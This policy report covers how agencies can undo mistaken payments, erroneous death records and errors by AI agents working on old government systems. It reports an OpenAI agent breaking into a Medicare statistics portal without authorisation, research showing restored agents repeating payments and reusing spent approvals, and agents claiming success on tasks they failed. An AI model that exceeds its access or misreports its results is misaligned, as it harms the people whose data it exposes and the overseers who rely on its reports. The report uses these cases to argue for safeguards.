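| Before release | Nothing to recover | $0 | 0 |
| After two days | $1,065,000 | $135,000 | 450 |
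| After three weeks | $120,000 | $1,080,000 | 3,600 |

If each remaining debt takes half an hour of staff time, the office needs 225 hours if it finds the mistake after two days and 1,800 hours if it finds it after three weeks. The shares are invented, but most offices would also have more debts left after a later discovery, because households that live from one payment to the next spend the money quickly.

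Each reversal needs a unique number too, because sending it twice would take back the $300 that the household was supposed to receive. A person should also compare the reversals' total with the duplicate file's before releasing them.

### What remains after the window closes

The agency's least forceful option is to ask the recipient's bank to return the money, but the bank can refuse. Since April 2025, Nacha's rules have required the bank to report its decision or the status of the request within ten banking days. But part 210 still adopts Nacha's 2021 rules, so this requirement may not apply to federal payments.

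The agency can also use offset, which means withholding what someone owes from later payments. Offset works well because the agency controls the money, but recipients may depend on it. A household that receives $300 a month and owes $300 would repay the debt in ten months if the agency withheld 10 percent of each payment. At 50 percent it would take two months, and at 100 percent the household would get nothing for a month.

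Social Security has recently used all three of those rates. It withheld a person's whole benefit by default until then-commissioner Martin O'Malley cut the rate to 10 percent in 2024. On March 7, 2025, the agency announced a return to 100 percent, and on April 25 it set the default at up to 50 percent, according to Empire Justice Center's *Default Withholding for T2 Overpayments Now 50 Percent*. The new default applies to retirement, survivor and disability benefits. The rate for Supplemental Security Income (SSI), which goes to people with very low incomes, stayed at 10 percent.

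Fortune's *Social Security goes after overpayments, reversing Biden policy* (2025) reported that the Social Security Administration had recovered $4.9 billion in overpayments in the previous year and had scheduled another $10.3 billion for repayment. It waived $302 million, or about six cents for every dollar it recovered. The agency can waive repayment if the person wasn't at fault and collecting the money would be "against equity and good conscience".

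Overpayments are still common in some programs. According to *Social Security Administration*, a page on the government's payment accuracy site, the inspector general's fiscal 2025 audit found that SSI had failed to get its estimated rate of improper and unknown payments below 10 percent.

In the duplicate-file example, some households would have a good case for a waiver. A family that had been waiting for back pay could reasonably have assumed that the second $300 was that money. Others would have noticed that they had been paid twice in one day. Someone has to read each request, and a review that took four hours at $40 an hour would cost $160, more than half the debt.

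The Empire Justice Center describes a recent audit which found that Social Security lacked clear standards for deciding when collecting a debt was likely to cost more than it could recover. An office should set such standards before it has thousands of small debts to process.

If a person has left the program, the agency has no benefit to withhold from, but it can refer an overdue federal debt to the Treasury, which can take the money from other federal payments, such as tax refunds. Before collecting a debt this way, the agency must give the person written notice of the debt and a chance to inspect the records, ask for a review and agree on a repayment plan (31 U.S.C. 3716). Social Security gives people about 90 days to ask for a waiver, a review or a lower rate before it starts withholding half their benefit.

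A reversal offers none of these protections. The money can leave the person's account on the day they learn of the mistake. That is acceptable when a computer has obviously paid someone twice, but an agency may also be tempted to use a reversal to avoid these protections when the facts are in dispute.

### The $80 million taken back from New York City

On February 4, 2025, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) paid New York City $80,481,861.42 under the Shelter and Services Program, which reimbursed local governments for sheltering migrants the Department of Homeland Security had released. At 16:03 on February 11, the federal government took the full amount back from the city's bank account through an ACH reversal. City of New York's *Second Amended Complaint* (2025) states that the city received no advance notice. If the payment settled on February 4, the reversal came on the last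 of the five banking days allowed for a reversal.

FEMA had reviewed and approved the city's expenses before paying. A week after taking the money back, it wrote to the city to raise concerns about illegal activity and ask for more information. By then, Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem had announced on social media that she had "clawed back the full payment".

The legal argument is mainly about the word "erroneous" in Part 210, which lets an agency reverse "any duplicate or erroneous entry". The city argues that reversals are essentially for clerical mistakes, and that this payment was sent once, to the right recipient, in the right amount. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) cites the same regulation as authority to recover a payment made in error. It also argues that FEMA was only withholding the money temporarily,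 and that the case is a contract dispute that belongs in another court.

The city's reading of the regulation is better. Part 210 doesn't define "erroneous", and it gives undefined terms the meaning they have in the ACH rules, which list specific errors. If "erroneous" covered any payment that an agency later regretted, the list would hardly limit anyone. The government can answer that part 210 overrides the ACH rules where the two conflict, and that separate grant rules let agencies recover improper payments, though those grant rules don't make a reversal the right way to recover them.

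No court appears to have settled the question. On March 5, 2025, Judge Jennifer Rearden refused to order the money's immediate return. She saw no irreparable harm because the funds were still set aside for the city, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *The City of New York v. Trump*. A government lawyer said at the hearing that the money would be available once the lawsuit was over, unless Congress revoked it, Newsday reported. The city later told the court that a federal spending website listed zero dollars set aside for it under its 2024 grants. As of July 2026, the judge had not ruled on the government's motion to dismiss the case.

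Decisions about the wider program have gone against FEMA, but none settles whether FEMA could use an ACH reversal against New York. GAO's *Department of Homeland Security–Application of the Impoundment Control Act* (2025) concluded that FEMA had broken the law that limits when the executive branch may withhold money Congress has appropriated. It also noted that FEMA had withdrawn funds it had already paid out. In *City of Chicago v. Department of Homeland Security*, another challenge to the program's end, a judge issued a preliminary injunction barring the government from freezing the program's money. Bloomberg Government's *FEMA Violated Law When It Ended Migrant Aid Grants, Judge Rules* (2026) reports that a federal judge in Washington State ruled on May 26, 2026, that ending the program was unlawful.

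The ACH rules gave the city little protection. A bank has 60 days to return an improper reversal on a consumer's account, but only two banking days on an organization's account. Nacha can fine a company up to $500,000 for the worst violations and order its bank to suspend it from sending payments, but part 210 exempts federal agencies from Nacha's enforcement rules.

An agency can build a better safeguard into its own software. Before sending a reversal, the software should require one of the permitted reasons and evidence for it. For a duplicate payment, the evidence is the number of the earlier payment, which the software can check. If an agent or official wants money back because the recipient was ineligible or broke a condition, the software should open a debt case, which starts with a notice. Large reversals should also need two people's approval. Determined senior officials could still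 take the money, but they would have to override the software and leave a record.

### Holding a file or chasing the money

Holding a suspicious file before release is cheaper for the agency than recovering the money afterwards, and it spares households a debt, but it delays their payments. If the example agency held all 400,000 payments for a day and only one household in 50 had to pay a $30 late fee as a result, the delay would cost households $240,000. That is more than the $135,000 still missing after the two-day reversal, and households would bear the cost every month if the agency held every file.

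The agency would bear little of that cost. Under part 210, an agency that fails to send a payment properly is liable for the recipient's loss only up to the amount of the payment. If a missing $300 led to an eviction, the household could recover at most $300 under this rule. An office that counted only its own losses would therefore hold too many payments.

Checking early is usually better. If the office builds the payment file a day before it has to, staff can examine it without paying anyone late. That file won't include changes households report on the last day, so the office needs a small second file for them.

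The office should also hold only the doubtful payments and release the rest. In the duplicate-file example, a program could hold the 4,000 payments that matched earlier ones by household, amount and month. The households wouldn't suffer, because they would already have June's money. A few of the held payments might be valid, such as a second $300 owed to a household as back pay, so a worker should review them and release any valid ones the same day.

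For wires and instant payments, a hold is nearly the only protection. The office could let its agent prepare these payments at any hour but have the software release them only during working hours, after a person has seen the total.

Every hold on a payment also needs a time limit. GAO found that FEMA had put grants under review and then paid out little or nothing, with no sign that the reviews were progressing. When a hold reaches its limit, the software should release the payment unless a named official has extended the hold and given a reason that the recipient can see and challenge.

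## Effects that no system can call back

Banks have rules for returning money, so an agency can often recover part of a mistaken payment within the first few days. Most other effects outside the agency are not covered by such rules. If an agent mails a letter, shares a file or sends an inspector to a house, an undo command changes only the agency's own records.

A program can go back to an earlier state, but the people and systems that received its output don't go back with it. Computer scientists call this the output commit problem, and it means that a program should confirm its state before it sends anything. *Task-State Governance* reports a user study in which 37 people compared a chat interface with a screen that labels actions as reversible, compensable or irreversible. They felt more in control of recovery with the labels, although the software's results were identical. An agency shouldn't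 treat that feeling as evidence that a product can recover more.

### What remains after the record is corrected

Once an agent discloses a file, nobody can make its readers forget it. The agency can ask the recipient to delete the file but usually can't check that they did. Waghmare and Sufi note that a backup can't undo a disclosure.

**Notices people rely on.** A household that receives a mistaken closure letter may borrow money or give up its apartment. A second letter correcting the error doesn't cancel the loan or bring back the lease.

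Once other bodies have copied an agency's data, they act on their copies under their own rules. They may close an account or refuse an application before any correction arrives.

**Physical enforcement.** If an officer detains someone because of a wrong flag, releasing them doesn't give back the days they spent in custody. If a contractor demolishes the wrong house, the agency can pay for the building but not for everything the family lost with it. Whoever carries out the order should check the current record just before acting, because a list printed on Monday won't show Tuesday's correction.

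**Missed deadlines.** If an agent files a household's appeal in the wrong queue, the household may miss a deadline. The agency can extend a deadline it controls, but a court or another program may refuse to extend its own. Software should keep the original receipt date of every document, so that the household can at least prove it filed on time.

**Harm while a benefit is stopped.** Back pay replaces the money, but it can't undo an eviction or a month without medicine.

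### A living person in the death records

Social Security's death records can cause most of these effects at once. The Social Security Administration receives death reports from families, funeral homes, banks, states and other agencies. It generally enters the date of death and stops any benefits when a report arrives. The Social Security Advisory Board's *Social Security and the Death Master File* (2019) explains that the agency often does this without a death certificate. The agency requires proof before it pays survivor benefits, or when a less reliable source, such as a neighbor, reports the death of someone who receives benefits.

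In 2025, the Social Security Administration entered 5.6 million deaths and found 12,504 of them to be wrong, according to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Beneficiaries Incorrectly Recorded as Deceased* (2026). That is about one in 448, not counting mistakes that nobody has noticed yet. If an AI agent took over this work and raised the error rate by a tenth of a percentage point, it would mark about 5,600 more living people as dead each year.

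Death records leave the Social Security Administration in two forms. Certain federal and state agencies get the full file, according to the administration's *Requesting SSA's Death Information*. The Commerce Department sells a public version, without the deaths that states reported, to other agencies and to private companies such as banks. State reports are generally more accurate, so these buyers get the less reliable part of the data.

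| Recipient | What it may do | What remains after Social Security corrects the record |
|---|---|---|
| Social Security's own payment system | Stop benefits | Staff must restart payments and pay what the person missed |
| Federal and state agencies with the full file | Stop their own payments or delay a refund | Each agency must reopen its own case |
| Treasury's Do Not Pay portal | Warn agencies against a payment | Any agency that stopped a payment must release it |
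| Banks and credit companies | Close accounts or deny credit | Each company must reverse its own decision |
| Customers of companies that resell the file | Any of the above | Social Security may not know who they are |

The Treasury portal now receives the full death file, but the Congressional Research Service's *The Social Security Administration's Death Data* notes that Social Security had no authority to share it with the portal until a law passed in December 2020.

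When Social Security has wrongly recorded a person as dead, it removes the death from its main database, which also removes it from the shared file, and updates its payment records. It then gives the person a letter to show to creditors, mortgage companies and doctors. The person has to deliver the correction, often to companies that have already acted on the error. If a bank has closed the person's account, it gets no notice to reopen it when the name disappears from the next edition of the file.

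Buyers are supposed to prevent some of this. MicroBilt, a data vendor, reprints terms under which buyers must load weekly or monthly updates and should investigate before acting against anyone listed as dead. A company that resells the file must pass these notices on. But the Social Security Advisory Board found that some buyers break the rules.

Corrections also go wrong inside Social Security. The SSA Office of the Inspector General found 24,219 beneficiaries with at least one wrong death recorded between 2020 and 2024, and checked a random sample of 175. In 78 cases, staff hadn't documented why they had recorded or removed the death, which makes it harder to judge any later death report about that person. In two cases, they hadn't updated the payment records to restart benefits. Two cases are too few for a good estimate, but the same share of all 24,219 would be about 280 people. In March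 2025, Social Security acknowledged that stopped benefits can cause hardship and that proving a mistake "will always seem too long and challenging", according to ThinkAdvisor (2025).

Wrongly recording a living person as dead can also expose their data. Between May 2007 and April 2010, the public Death Master File included the names, birth dates and Social Security numbers of 36,657 living people, according to Dark Reading's *Inspector General's office finds that thousands of people on the Death Master*. A follow-up review by the SSA Office of the Inspector General found that later changes reduced the risk, but removing a name from new editions doesn't remove it from old ones.

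### Living immigrants added on purpose

In April 2025, the Social Security Administration (SSA) added 6,231 living immigrants to its death records. The Department of Homeland Security had reported that their parole, a temporary permission to be in the country, had ended. Acting commissioner Leland Dudek ordered the change, according to a letter from the SSA Office of the Inspector General (2025). *Trump administration invalidates Social Security numbers of immigrants* (CBS News) reported, citing sources, that the agency had entered false dates of death. An administration official linked the people to terrorist watch lists or criminal records, but *Social Security lists thousands of living immigrants as dead* reported that the administration gave no evidence.

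By April 18, nearly three dozen of the immigrants listed as dead had gone to Social Security offices, proved they were alive and had their records restored, according to press reports collected in the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Social Security Administration misclassifies certain immigrants as dead*. They were fewer than 1 percent of those listed. The agency removed the remaining death entries in early June. If the entries went out with the normal updates, a company with a weekly subscription could have loaded about eight files listing these people as dead.

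Correcting the death records didn't return the immigrants to their earlier position. From June 23, Social Security marked them instead as people without current immigration status. The New York Times reported that they now appeared as "unverified" in a system that banks use to check Social Security numbers.

A larger plan could have made it dangerous to ask for a correction. In June 2026, Jeremiah Schofield, a former Social Security executive, alleged that Homeland Security had sent the agency a second list, of 2.7 million people to mark as dead. According to Schofield, a DOGE member acknowledged in a meeting that the aim was to make the people on the list either leave the country or come to a Social Security office for help, where they would face detention. To Schofield's knowledge, the agency had not marked them as dead by October 2025.

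Officials made these entries deliberately, so better error checking wouldn't have stopped them. But a bank can't tell whether an official ordered a false death record or a clerk created it by mistyping, and the person needs the same repair either way.

### The Medicare portal breach

A disclosure can happen even when the agency runs no agents. On June 19, 2026, an internal OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from government emails and text messages.

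The agent found a way to make the server run its instructions without a password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI told the government it had found no evidence that the agent read patient records or personal information, or deleted anything. The government can delete the test file and fix the vulnerability, but it can't undo the agent's reading of the files and settings. It also has to rely largely on OpenAI to find out what the agent read and whether copies remain.

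The government had no chance to respond early. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12 but didn't report it until September 10, 83 days after it happened. The team emailed an inbox for tips from the public, where staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later. Staff confirmed the vulnerability on September 15, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email.

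Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). His government plans a regulator that could penalize AI companies for failing to report such incidents quickly. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologized for the unauthorized access and for how it handled the response. Faster reporting would help an agency fix the vulnerability sooner, but only keeping sensitive data off a public-facing server limits what an intruder can read there.

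### Holding messages before they leave

An outgoing queue gives staff time to catch a mistake. When the example agency's agent closes a case, the software holds the letter in the queue for a set time before sending it. The agent closed 1,200 cases an hour for fifteen hours before staff noticed the mistake at 09:00. With a delay of *h* hours, the number of letters already sent by then is 1,200 × (15 − *h*), or zero if *h* is 15 or more.

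| Delay | Letters gone at 09:00 | Letters staff can still stop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18,000 | 0 |
| 4 hours | 13,200 | 4,800 |
| 12 hours | 3,600 | 14,400 |
| 16 hours | 0 | 18,000 |

Even a 16-hour hold would be too short if it began on a Friday evening, because the letters would leave on Saturday while the office was empty. Holding each letter until noon on the next working day avoids this. Just before sending a letter, the software should check the case again and cancel the letter if the case is open. It should also date the letter with the day it leaves, so that the delay doesn't shorten the household's time to appeal.

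Delaying a message helps less with mistakes that nobody is likely to spot in time, such as including another person's file in a reply. Where such mistakes are possible, the agent should only be able to draft the message, and a worker should check the contents and the address before sending it.

If a message does get out, the office needs to know who has it. Each time the software sends data, it should record the recipient, the values, the time and a message number. The office can then send a correction that refers to the original message and gives the right value, and ask the recipient to reverse anything it did because of the wrong one. Recipients should have to confirm that they have done so and pass the correction on to anyone they sent the data to. Data-sharing agreements can require this, and the office can stop sending data to bodies that don't comply.

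If the example agency had sent all 18,000 closures to each of four other bodies, it would have to send 72,000 corrections. Even if the recipients' software handled and confirmed 95 percent of them, staff would have to follow up on the remaining 3,600. At ten minutes each, that would take 600 hours.

### How a restored agent can pay twice

Unique request numbers prevent duplicate payments and letters only if a repeated request carries the same number. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how an AI agent can break this protection when software restores the agent to an earlier point.

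In one example, a user asks an agent to pay Bob $500. The agent makes up a reference number and sends the payment. It then contacts a service that Bob controls, whose faulty reply crashes the agent. The software restores the agent to the moment before the payment, so the agent has no record of having paid. It tries again with a new reference number, and the bank accepts this as a separate payment, so Bob gets $1,000.

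Ordinary programs usually repeat a request exactly, but a language model generates it again each time. Small rounding differences can change the text even at the setting meant to make the model's output most predictable. Zheng and colleagues tested this with a coding agent and a simulated bank. All 10 runs with a restore produced a duplicate payment, while none of the 10 runs without one did. They also reviewed 12 agent frameworks, the software developers use to build agents, and found none that guarantees each tool call takes effect exactly once.

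Restoring an agent can also let a used approval be used again. Suppose a manager approves the deletion of one client's data, and the agent carries it out. An employee then restores the agent to the moment after the approval and tells it to delete another client's data. In the tests, the second deletion went through both times when the server checked only that the approval was genuine, but never when the server kept its own list of used approvals. An office should therefore store that list where restoring the agent can't change it.

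ACRFence, the proposed fix, sits between the agent and its tools and records every irreversible call. After a restore, a second model compares each new call with the record:

- If the call means the same as an earlier one, ACRFence returns the old result without running it again.
- If it differs in substance, such as the recipient, ACRFence blocks it until someone explicitly starts a new branch of work.
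- If it reuses a spent approval, ACRFence warns the agent before the call runs.

Zheng and colleagues demonstrated the problem, but they didn't build or test this solution, ACRFence. The second model could also misjudge a call, or an attacker could fool it. A later study, *Resume Means Resume* (2026), measured how five frameworks behave when they resume work and provided a fix for the part that saves and restores the agent.

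For predictable tasks, an office can use a simpler method, in which ordinary code, not the agent, builds each request number from the case, the month and the purpose. The number will then be the same after a restore. If a new request has the same number as an earlier one but a different amount or address, the software should stop and ask a worker.

*Always-On Agents*, which classifies 435 works, calls rollback "the rarest capability" in the life cycle of an agent's stored data. It also treats rollback as a new means of attack, which is consistent with the results from the restored payment agent.

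### Decisions to make beforehand

Some mistakes leave a person worse off even after the agency has corrected every record and paid compensation. Most of the actions that cause this kind of harm belong in class R4, and the others are severe enough to need the same care. Someone has to decide whether to take these actions before the agent acts.

| Action | What to settle first |
|---|---|
| Share or publish personal data | A person approves the exact contents and recipients |
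| Record a death, or another status that outside bodies act on | Staff have proof, or a second independent source, before the record leaves the agency |
| Detain someone or demolish a building | A named official checks the current record, and the person affected has had any hearing the law requires |
| Reject a claim because a deadline has passed | A worker rules out a fault by the agency |
| Stop a benefit that pays for food or rent | A worker reviews the facts and hears from the household |

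When the facts are uncertain, Social Security should prefer the mistake it can repair. If it keeps paying someone who has died, it can often reclaim the money from the bank. If it tells banks and other agencies that a living person is dead, it can't reverse what they do next. Checking would take staff time, since at the 2025 error rate they would review about 448 reports to find one mistake. But the agency could continue to stop benefits promptly and delay only the sharing of deaths it hasn't proved.

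## Adding reversal to old government systems

Most of the safeguards described so far are fairly easy to build into new software. But governments keep many of their most important records in programs written decades ago, and an AI agent with write access would often have to work with those programs.

These programs typically run on a mainframe, a large central computer that processes records in overnight batches. Many are written in COBOL, a business programming language from the 1950s. When such a program changes a record, it usually overwrites the old values. Some of the oldest designs are better at preserving them, because each night's run reads the previous day's master file and writes a new one. The earlier file survives until someone reuses the space.

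Few people know all the rules in these programs. OpenAI's *Advancing coding in low‑resource programming languages* explains that the documentation is often incomplete, the original developers have left, and important business rules exist only in the code. Social Security built its own database system in the 1980s, and even minor changes to its core programs could cause failures in others, according to WIRED's *DOGE Plans to Rebuild SSA Code Base in Months*. *The Untold Saga Of What Happened When DOGE Stormed Social Security* (Hager, 2025) describes the agency's chart of its systems, a 20-foot roll of paper that Leland Dudek called the "Dead Sea Scroll".

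### The state of the most critical systems

In 2019, GAO named the ten old federal systems most in need of replacement. They were about 8 to 51 years old and cost about $337 million a year to run, according to GAO's *Agencies Need to Continue Addressing Critical Legacy Systems* (2023). By July 2025, agencies had finished replacing three, and the other seven were 23 to 59 years old, FedScoop reported. GAO also drew up a new list of 11 critical systems, of which eight use outdated languages, seven have known security vulnerabilities and four have unsupported hardware or software, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Identifies 11 Most Critical Legacy Tech in Need of Modernization*. The government spends more than $100 billion a year on IT, but GAO's *IT Dashboard* found in October 2026 that agencies' ratings of these investments don't fully consider the risks.

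The tax system shows how long a replacement can take. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) keeps its authoritative record of individual tax accounts in the Individual Master File, which GAO described in 2023 as 60 years old. GAO's *IRS Is Developing a New Modernization Framework* (2025) reports that the IRS began replacing it in 2009, had spent $2 billion by September 2024 and planned to finish in fiscal 2028. In March 2025, the IRS paused its modernization programs to reconsider its priorities. FedScoop reports that some other paused technology work, such as call center modernization, has since resumed.

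An agency that wants to use AI agents soon can't wait for projects like this, but it can add protections around the old system. The table lists five, roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

| Addition | What the office can then undo | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of each record before the agent changes it | The agent's own changes, one record at a time | Whatever the batches did afterwards |
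| A log of changes read from the database | Changes by any program, including batches | The reason for each change, and files outside the database |
| A holding area | Any change the office hasn't released yet | Mistakes that nobody notices before the release |
| A gateway | Every action it offers to agents | Changes by staff and other programs |
| Replacement of one function at a time | Whatever the new function does, if it keeps a history | Functions still on the old system |

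### Copies and change logs

A small program between the agent and the old system can make the copies. It reads the record, saves a copy where the agent can't edit it, and only then passes on the agent's change. Copies of all 18,000 wrongly closed cases at two kilobytes each would take up 36 megabytes. As with a cancelling entry, the office should restore a field only if nobody has changed it since the agent did.

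Saved copies are just as useful when people order the changes. Robles (2026), in *SSA 'corrects' millions of Social Security Number database files*, reported that the Social Security Administration described a mass correction of its number records as part of preventing fraud, while at least one group raised concerns. If a change like that altered some correct records, staff could restore them from saved copies.

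The second addition uses the log that most databases already keep for crash recovery. Separate software reads the log and stores each change permanently, without any modification to the COBOL programs. Unlike the copies, this log includes changes made by the batches, so the office can find out that closing a case at 18:40 led to a change in the family's child care plan at 01:00.

The office has to check what its log contains. Some databases record only new values unless an administrator changes a setting. If every program uses the same login, the log can't show which changes the agent made. Commercial log readers probably won't work with a database as unusual as Social Security's. Someone still has to write and test the program that puts old values back.

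### Holding changes until 10:00

A holding area is a separate table where the agent's changes wait until a program writes them to the case records at a set time. If the example agency had released its agent's changes at 10:00 each morning, staff would have found 18,000 closures waiting at 09:00 and every case still open. They could have discarded all the closures and redone the few genuine ones later, instead of spending 1,500 hours reopening cases. No batch would have acted on the closures, and the print vendor would have had no letters to mail.

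The difficulty is that the overnight batches run before 10:00. Suppose they start at midnight, take six hours and calculate the amounts for the noon payment file. They could be delayed until 05:00 at the latest and still meet the 11:00 deadline for building that file, but staff might then be unable to use the case system for most of the morning.

| Release time | Wrong closures that get through | Genuine changes already waiting |
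|---|---|---|
| Midnight, before the usual batches | 7,200 | Reach the noon file |
| 05:00, before the latest possible batches | 13,200 | Reach the noon file |
| 10:00 | None | Miss the batches |

If the office releases changes at 10:00 and can't run the batches late, genuine closures still reach the payment file as long as the program that builds it checks each case's status, but new amounts don't. If the table held 200 benefit increases averaging $40 and 50 new awards of $300, the file would be $23,000 short, and 250 households would need a supplementary payment. Care plans linked to the closed cases would also stay open for another day.

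The office could avoid most of this by holding only closures and cuts until 10:00 and releasing increases and new awards at midnight under a cap. Some mistaken increases would get through and become overpayments. The agent could instead finish its work for each monthly payment a day early. On other nights, a day's delay would matter much less.

A waiting change can also go out of date. If the agent proposes a closure at 20:00 and the household reports a lower income at 08:30, the release program should send the closure to a worker. The agent must also be able to see its own waiting changes. Otherwise, it may find the case still open, conclude that its request failed and send it again.

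### A gateway, then one function at a time

A gateway is a program that is the agent's only way into the old system. The agent has no mainframe login and can request only the functions the gateway offers, such as changing an address or proposing a closure. The gateway saves the old record, counts the request against the cap and puts the change in the holding area. The office can therefore set all its rules for agents in one place. According to GAO, the IRS plans to replace its earlier programs with nine initiatives, including a unified programming interface, which is a standard way for software to reach its systems. A gateway could be built on an interface like that.

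If the old system has no such interface, the gateway has to fill in the same screens a clerk uses. A change to a screen's layout could then put a value in the wrong field, so the gateway should read each record back after writing it. The office also has to block every other route into the system, because an agent that found a mainframe password, as the PocketOS agent found an access token, could bypass the gateway.

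With gradual replacement, the office moves one function, such as address changes, to a new program and leaves the rest on the mainframe. The new program can store every change permanently, as in event sourcing. It also copies each new address to the old database, so the batch jobs still work and the office can switch back to the old function if the new one fails.

*COBOL still runs critical business systems* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a market moving toward gradual modernization because decades of business rules and data links surround the code. Gradual modernization can still be slow. The IRS planned to replace selected functions of its master file by 2014, but the target date slipped to 2023. GAO found in 2023 that six of nine IRS programs to replace old systems had no plan for retiring those systems. An agency that runs the old and new systems together has to pay for both and keep their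 data consistent.

### Has AI made rewriting cheap?

If AI can rewrite the whole system in a few weeks, an agency might do better to skip these additions. The best evidence for this is Sumner (2026), *Rewriting Bun in Rust*. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code, and its developers work at Anthropic. Sumner used Anthropic's Claude, with up to about 64 copies working at once, to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of code into the programming language Rust in 11 days. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year. The AI use would have cost about $165,000 at list prices, less than a ten-thousandth of what the IRS has spent on its master file. Sumner rejected gradual replacement because it adds temporary code that somebody has to delete later.

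Writing new code now takes much less work, but proving that it gives the same answers as the old code has not become easier to the same extent. Bun already had a test suite that makes more than a million checks and works whichever language Bun is written in. A benefits agency whose rules exist only in its code is unlikely to have anything similar.

Even with those tests, the rewrite introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. Translating COBOL can cause the same kind of fault. COBOL normally drops extra decimal places unless the programmer specifies rounding, so a benefit of $212.678 becomes $212.67, while a translation that rounds would pay $212.68. In an income calculation, a one-cent difference could put a household on the wrong side of a limit.

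AI models have had mixed results in tests of such work. Vals AI's *Code Migration* (2026) had models rewrite programs in another language and checked the results with hidden tests. The best model passed 69.83 percent. Among 120 migrations between modern languages, only one model reproduced any program completely, and it completed six. The published averages imply that the nine highest-ranked models all scored about 68 to 70 percent on the ten COBOL programs. Such close scores suggest that the models faced the same obstacle, possibly in the tests themselves, which Vals AI has since revised.

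An agent's report of success isn't proof either. In Factory's *Legacy-Bench*, a test of early-2026 models on old programming languages, agents judged that they had succeeded in 97 percent of the attempts they failed.

An office can create its own test by running the old and new programs in parallel and comparing their results. If they agree on 99.99 percent of 400,000 cases, 40 households still get a different answer each month. Rare rules are harder to test. If a rule comes up only three times a year on average, a one-month comparison has a 78 percent chance of missing it, and a full year still has a 5 percent chance. Replaying several past years would help, but only if the office still has the original inputs. A system that overwrites its records has lost them. A change log started now would therefore provide test cases for a later rewrite, as well as a way to undo mistakes.

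When the two programs disagree, someone also has to decide which one follows the law, because the old program may have been wrong for years. AI can speed up part of this work. Kalohia (2026), in *Leveraging Generative AI for Extracting Business Requirements*, reports analyzing 3.4 million lines of old code about 3.2 to 3.3 times faster with AI. This gain is useful but far smaller than Sumner's, and people who know the relevant law must still check the extracted rules.

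### The plan to move Social Security quickly

In March 2025, WIRED reported that DOGE planned to move all of Social Security's COBOL code to a modern language within a few months, which would probably require AI. An agency technologist warned WIRED of "invisible errors and omissions". The agency had begun an earlier five-year migration in 2017 but stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, according to heise online's *DOGE apparently wants to replace COBOL at the US Social Security Fund*.

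The fast migration evidently didn't happen on that schedule. The Social Security Administration's *FY27 Good Accounting Obligation in Government Act Report*, with information up to February 25, 2026, still refers to "our old systems" and to modernization over several years. Nobody appears to have announced that the plan was finished or cancelled. Services have improved in the meantime, and the agency has eliminated 29 hours of weekly website downtime, according to *Social Security Administration Reports Best Performance in Agency History* (2026).

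The agency also wrote that it would implement some of the auditors' recommendations in its modernization project rather than in the old systems. That avoids doing the work twice. But if an agency also left reversal to the modernization project and gave AI agents write access in the meantime, it would have no protection during the years when it most needed it.

### Should agents wait for the gateway?

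On one view, old systems make a legal requirement for reversal unworkable. A few experts would have to do the work, and a mistake in an old program could stop payments. Agencies have also lost staff. Social Security had fewer employees in January 2026 than at any time since 1967, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Trump Administration Personnel Policies Harming Social Security Customer Service*. MeriTalk (2026), citing a GAO review, reported that the loss of experienced IT purchasing staff at the IRS delayed updates to paper-processing systems for the 2026 filing season. A strict deadline might lead mainly to waivers, and the agencies with the longest backlogs could be the last to get help from agents. Clerks and scripts also already change the same records that agents would, without a gateway.

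The opposite position is that an agent should get no write access until the gateway exists. This rule sets no deadline for changing the old system, because an agency can always continue without giving an agent write access. Until the gateway is ready, the agent can read cases and draft changes for a worker to enter. At one minute each, entering the example agency's 300 daily closures would take five hours of staff time. A worker who trusted a faulty agent completely could enter 60 wrong closures an hour, or 480 in an eight-hour shift, compared with the 1,200 an hour that the agent closed on its own.

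The second position is stronger, especially if the rule applies to one function at a time. An agency could let an agent change addresses once the gateway covers those changes, and have workers handle closures until it covers those too. Congress is considering a slower approach. A House bill introduced on April 21, 2026, would require agencies to list all their old systems and write five-year plans for updating or retiring them, according to the consultancy CGI (2026). The lists could also note which systems save a copy of a record before changing it.

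Even if agents are banned from write access, an overworked clerk might let one operate the case screens under the clerk's own login, and the log would then show the agent's changes as the clerk's. The ban would have to cover this too, and the office could look for it by checking for logins that change records faster than anyone can type.

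## What current rules say about rollback and recovery

None of the main US federal rules forbids an agency from giving an AI agent write access before the agency can undo the agent's changes. Most of the rules that apply call for human oversight, which lets a person review what the agent does, or a stop function, which lets that person halt it. Far fewer call for rollback, which undoes what the agent has already done. Halting the agent instantly at 09:00 would still have left the example agency with 18,000 wrongly closed cases.

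### The OMB memo

The main federal rule on agencies' use of AI is *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), usually called M-25-21. It is a memo from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management policy for the executive branch. It binds federal executive agencies, including independent regulators, but doesn't cover national security systems or state governments, so a state food assistance office doesn't have to follow it. It also creates no rights for the public, so a household couldn't sue under it if an AI agent wrongly closed its case.

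Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to adopt seven minimum practices for "high-impact" AI. They must test the AI before deployment, write an impact assessment, monitor the AI, train its operators, provide human oversight, offer a remedy to people it affects, and let users and the public comment. If a high-impact use doesn't comply, the agency must safely stop using the AI.

The memo comes closest to addressing recovery in its oversight practice, which says that, "when practicable and consistent with existing agency practices", the AI must have a fail-safe that minimizes the risk of significant harm. The memo doesn't mention rollback, and an agency could reasonably argue that a pause button is a fail-safe. An agency with an old mainframe could also argue that anything more is impracticable, even though its records may be the hardest to repair.

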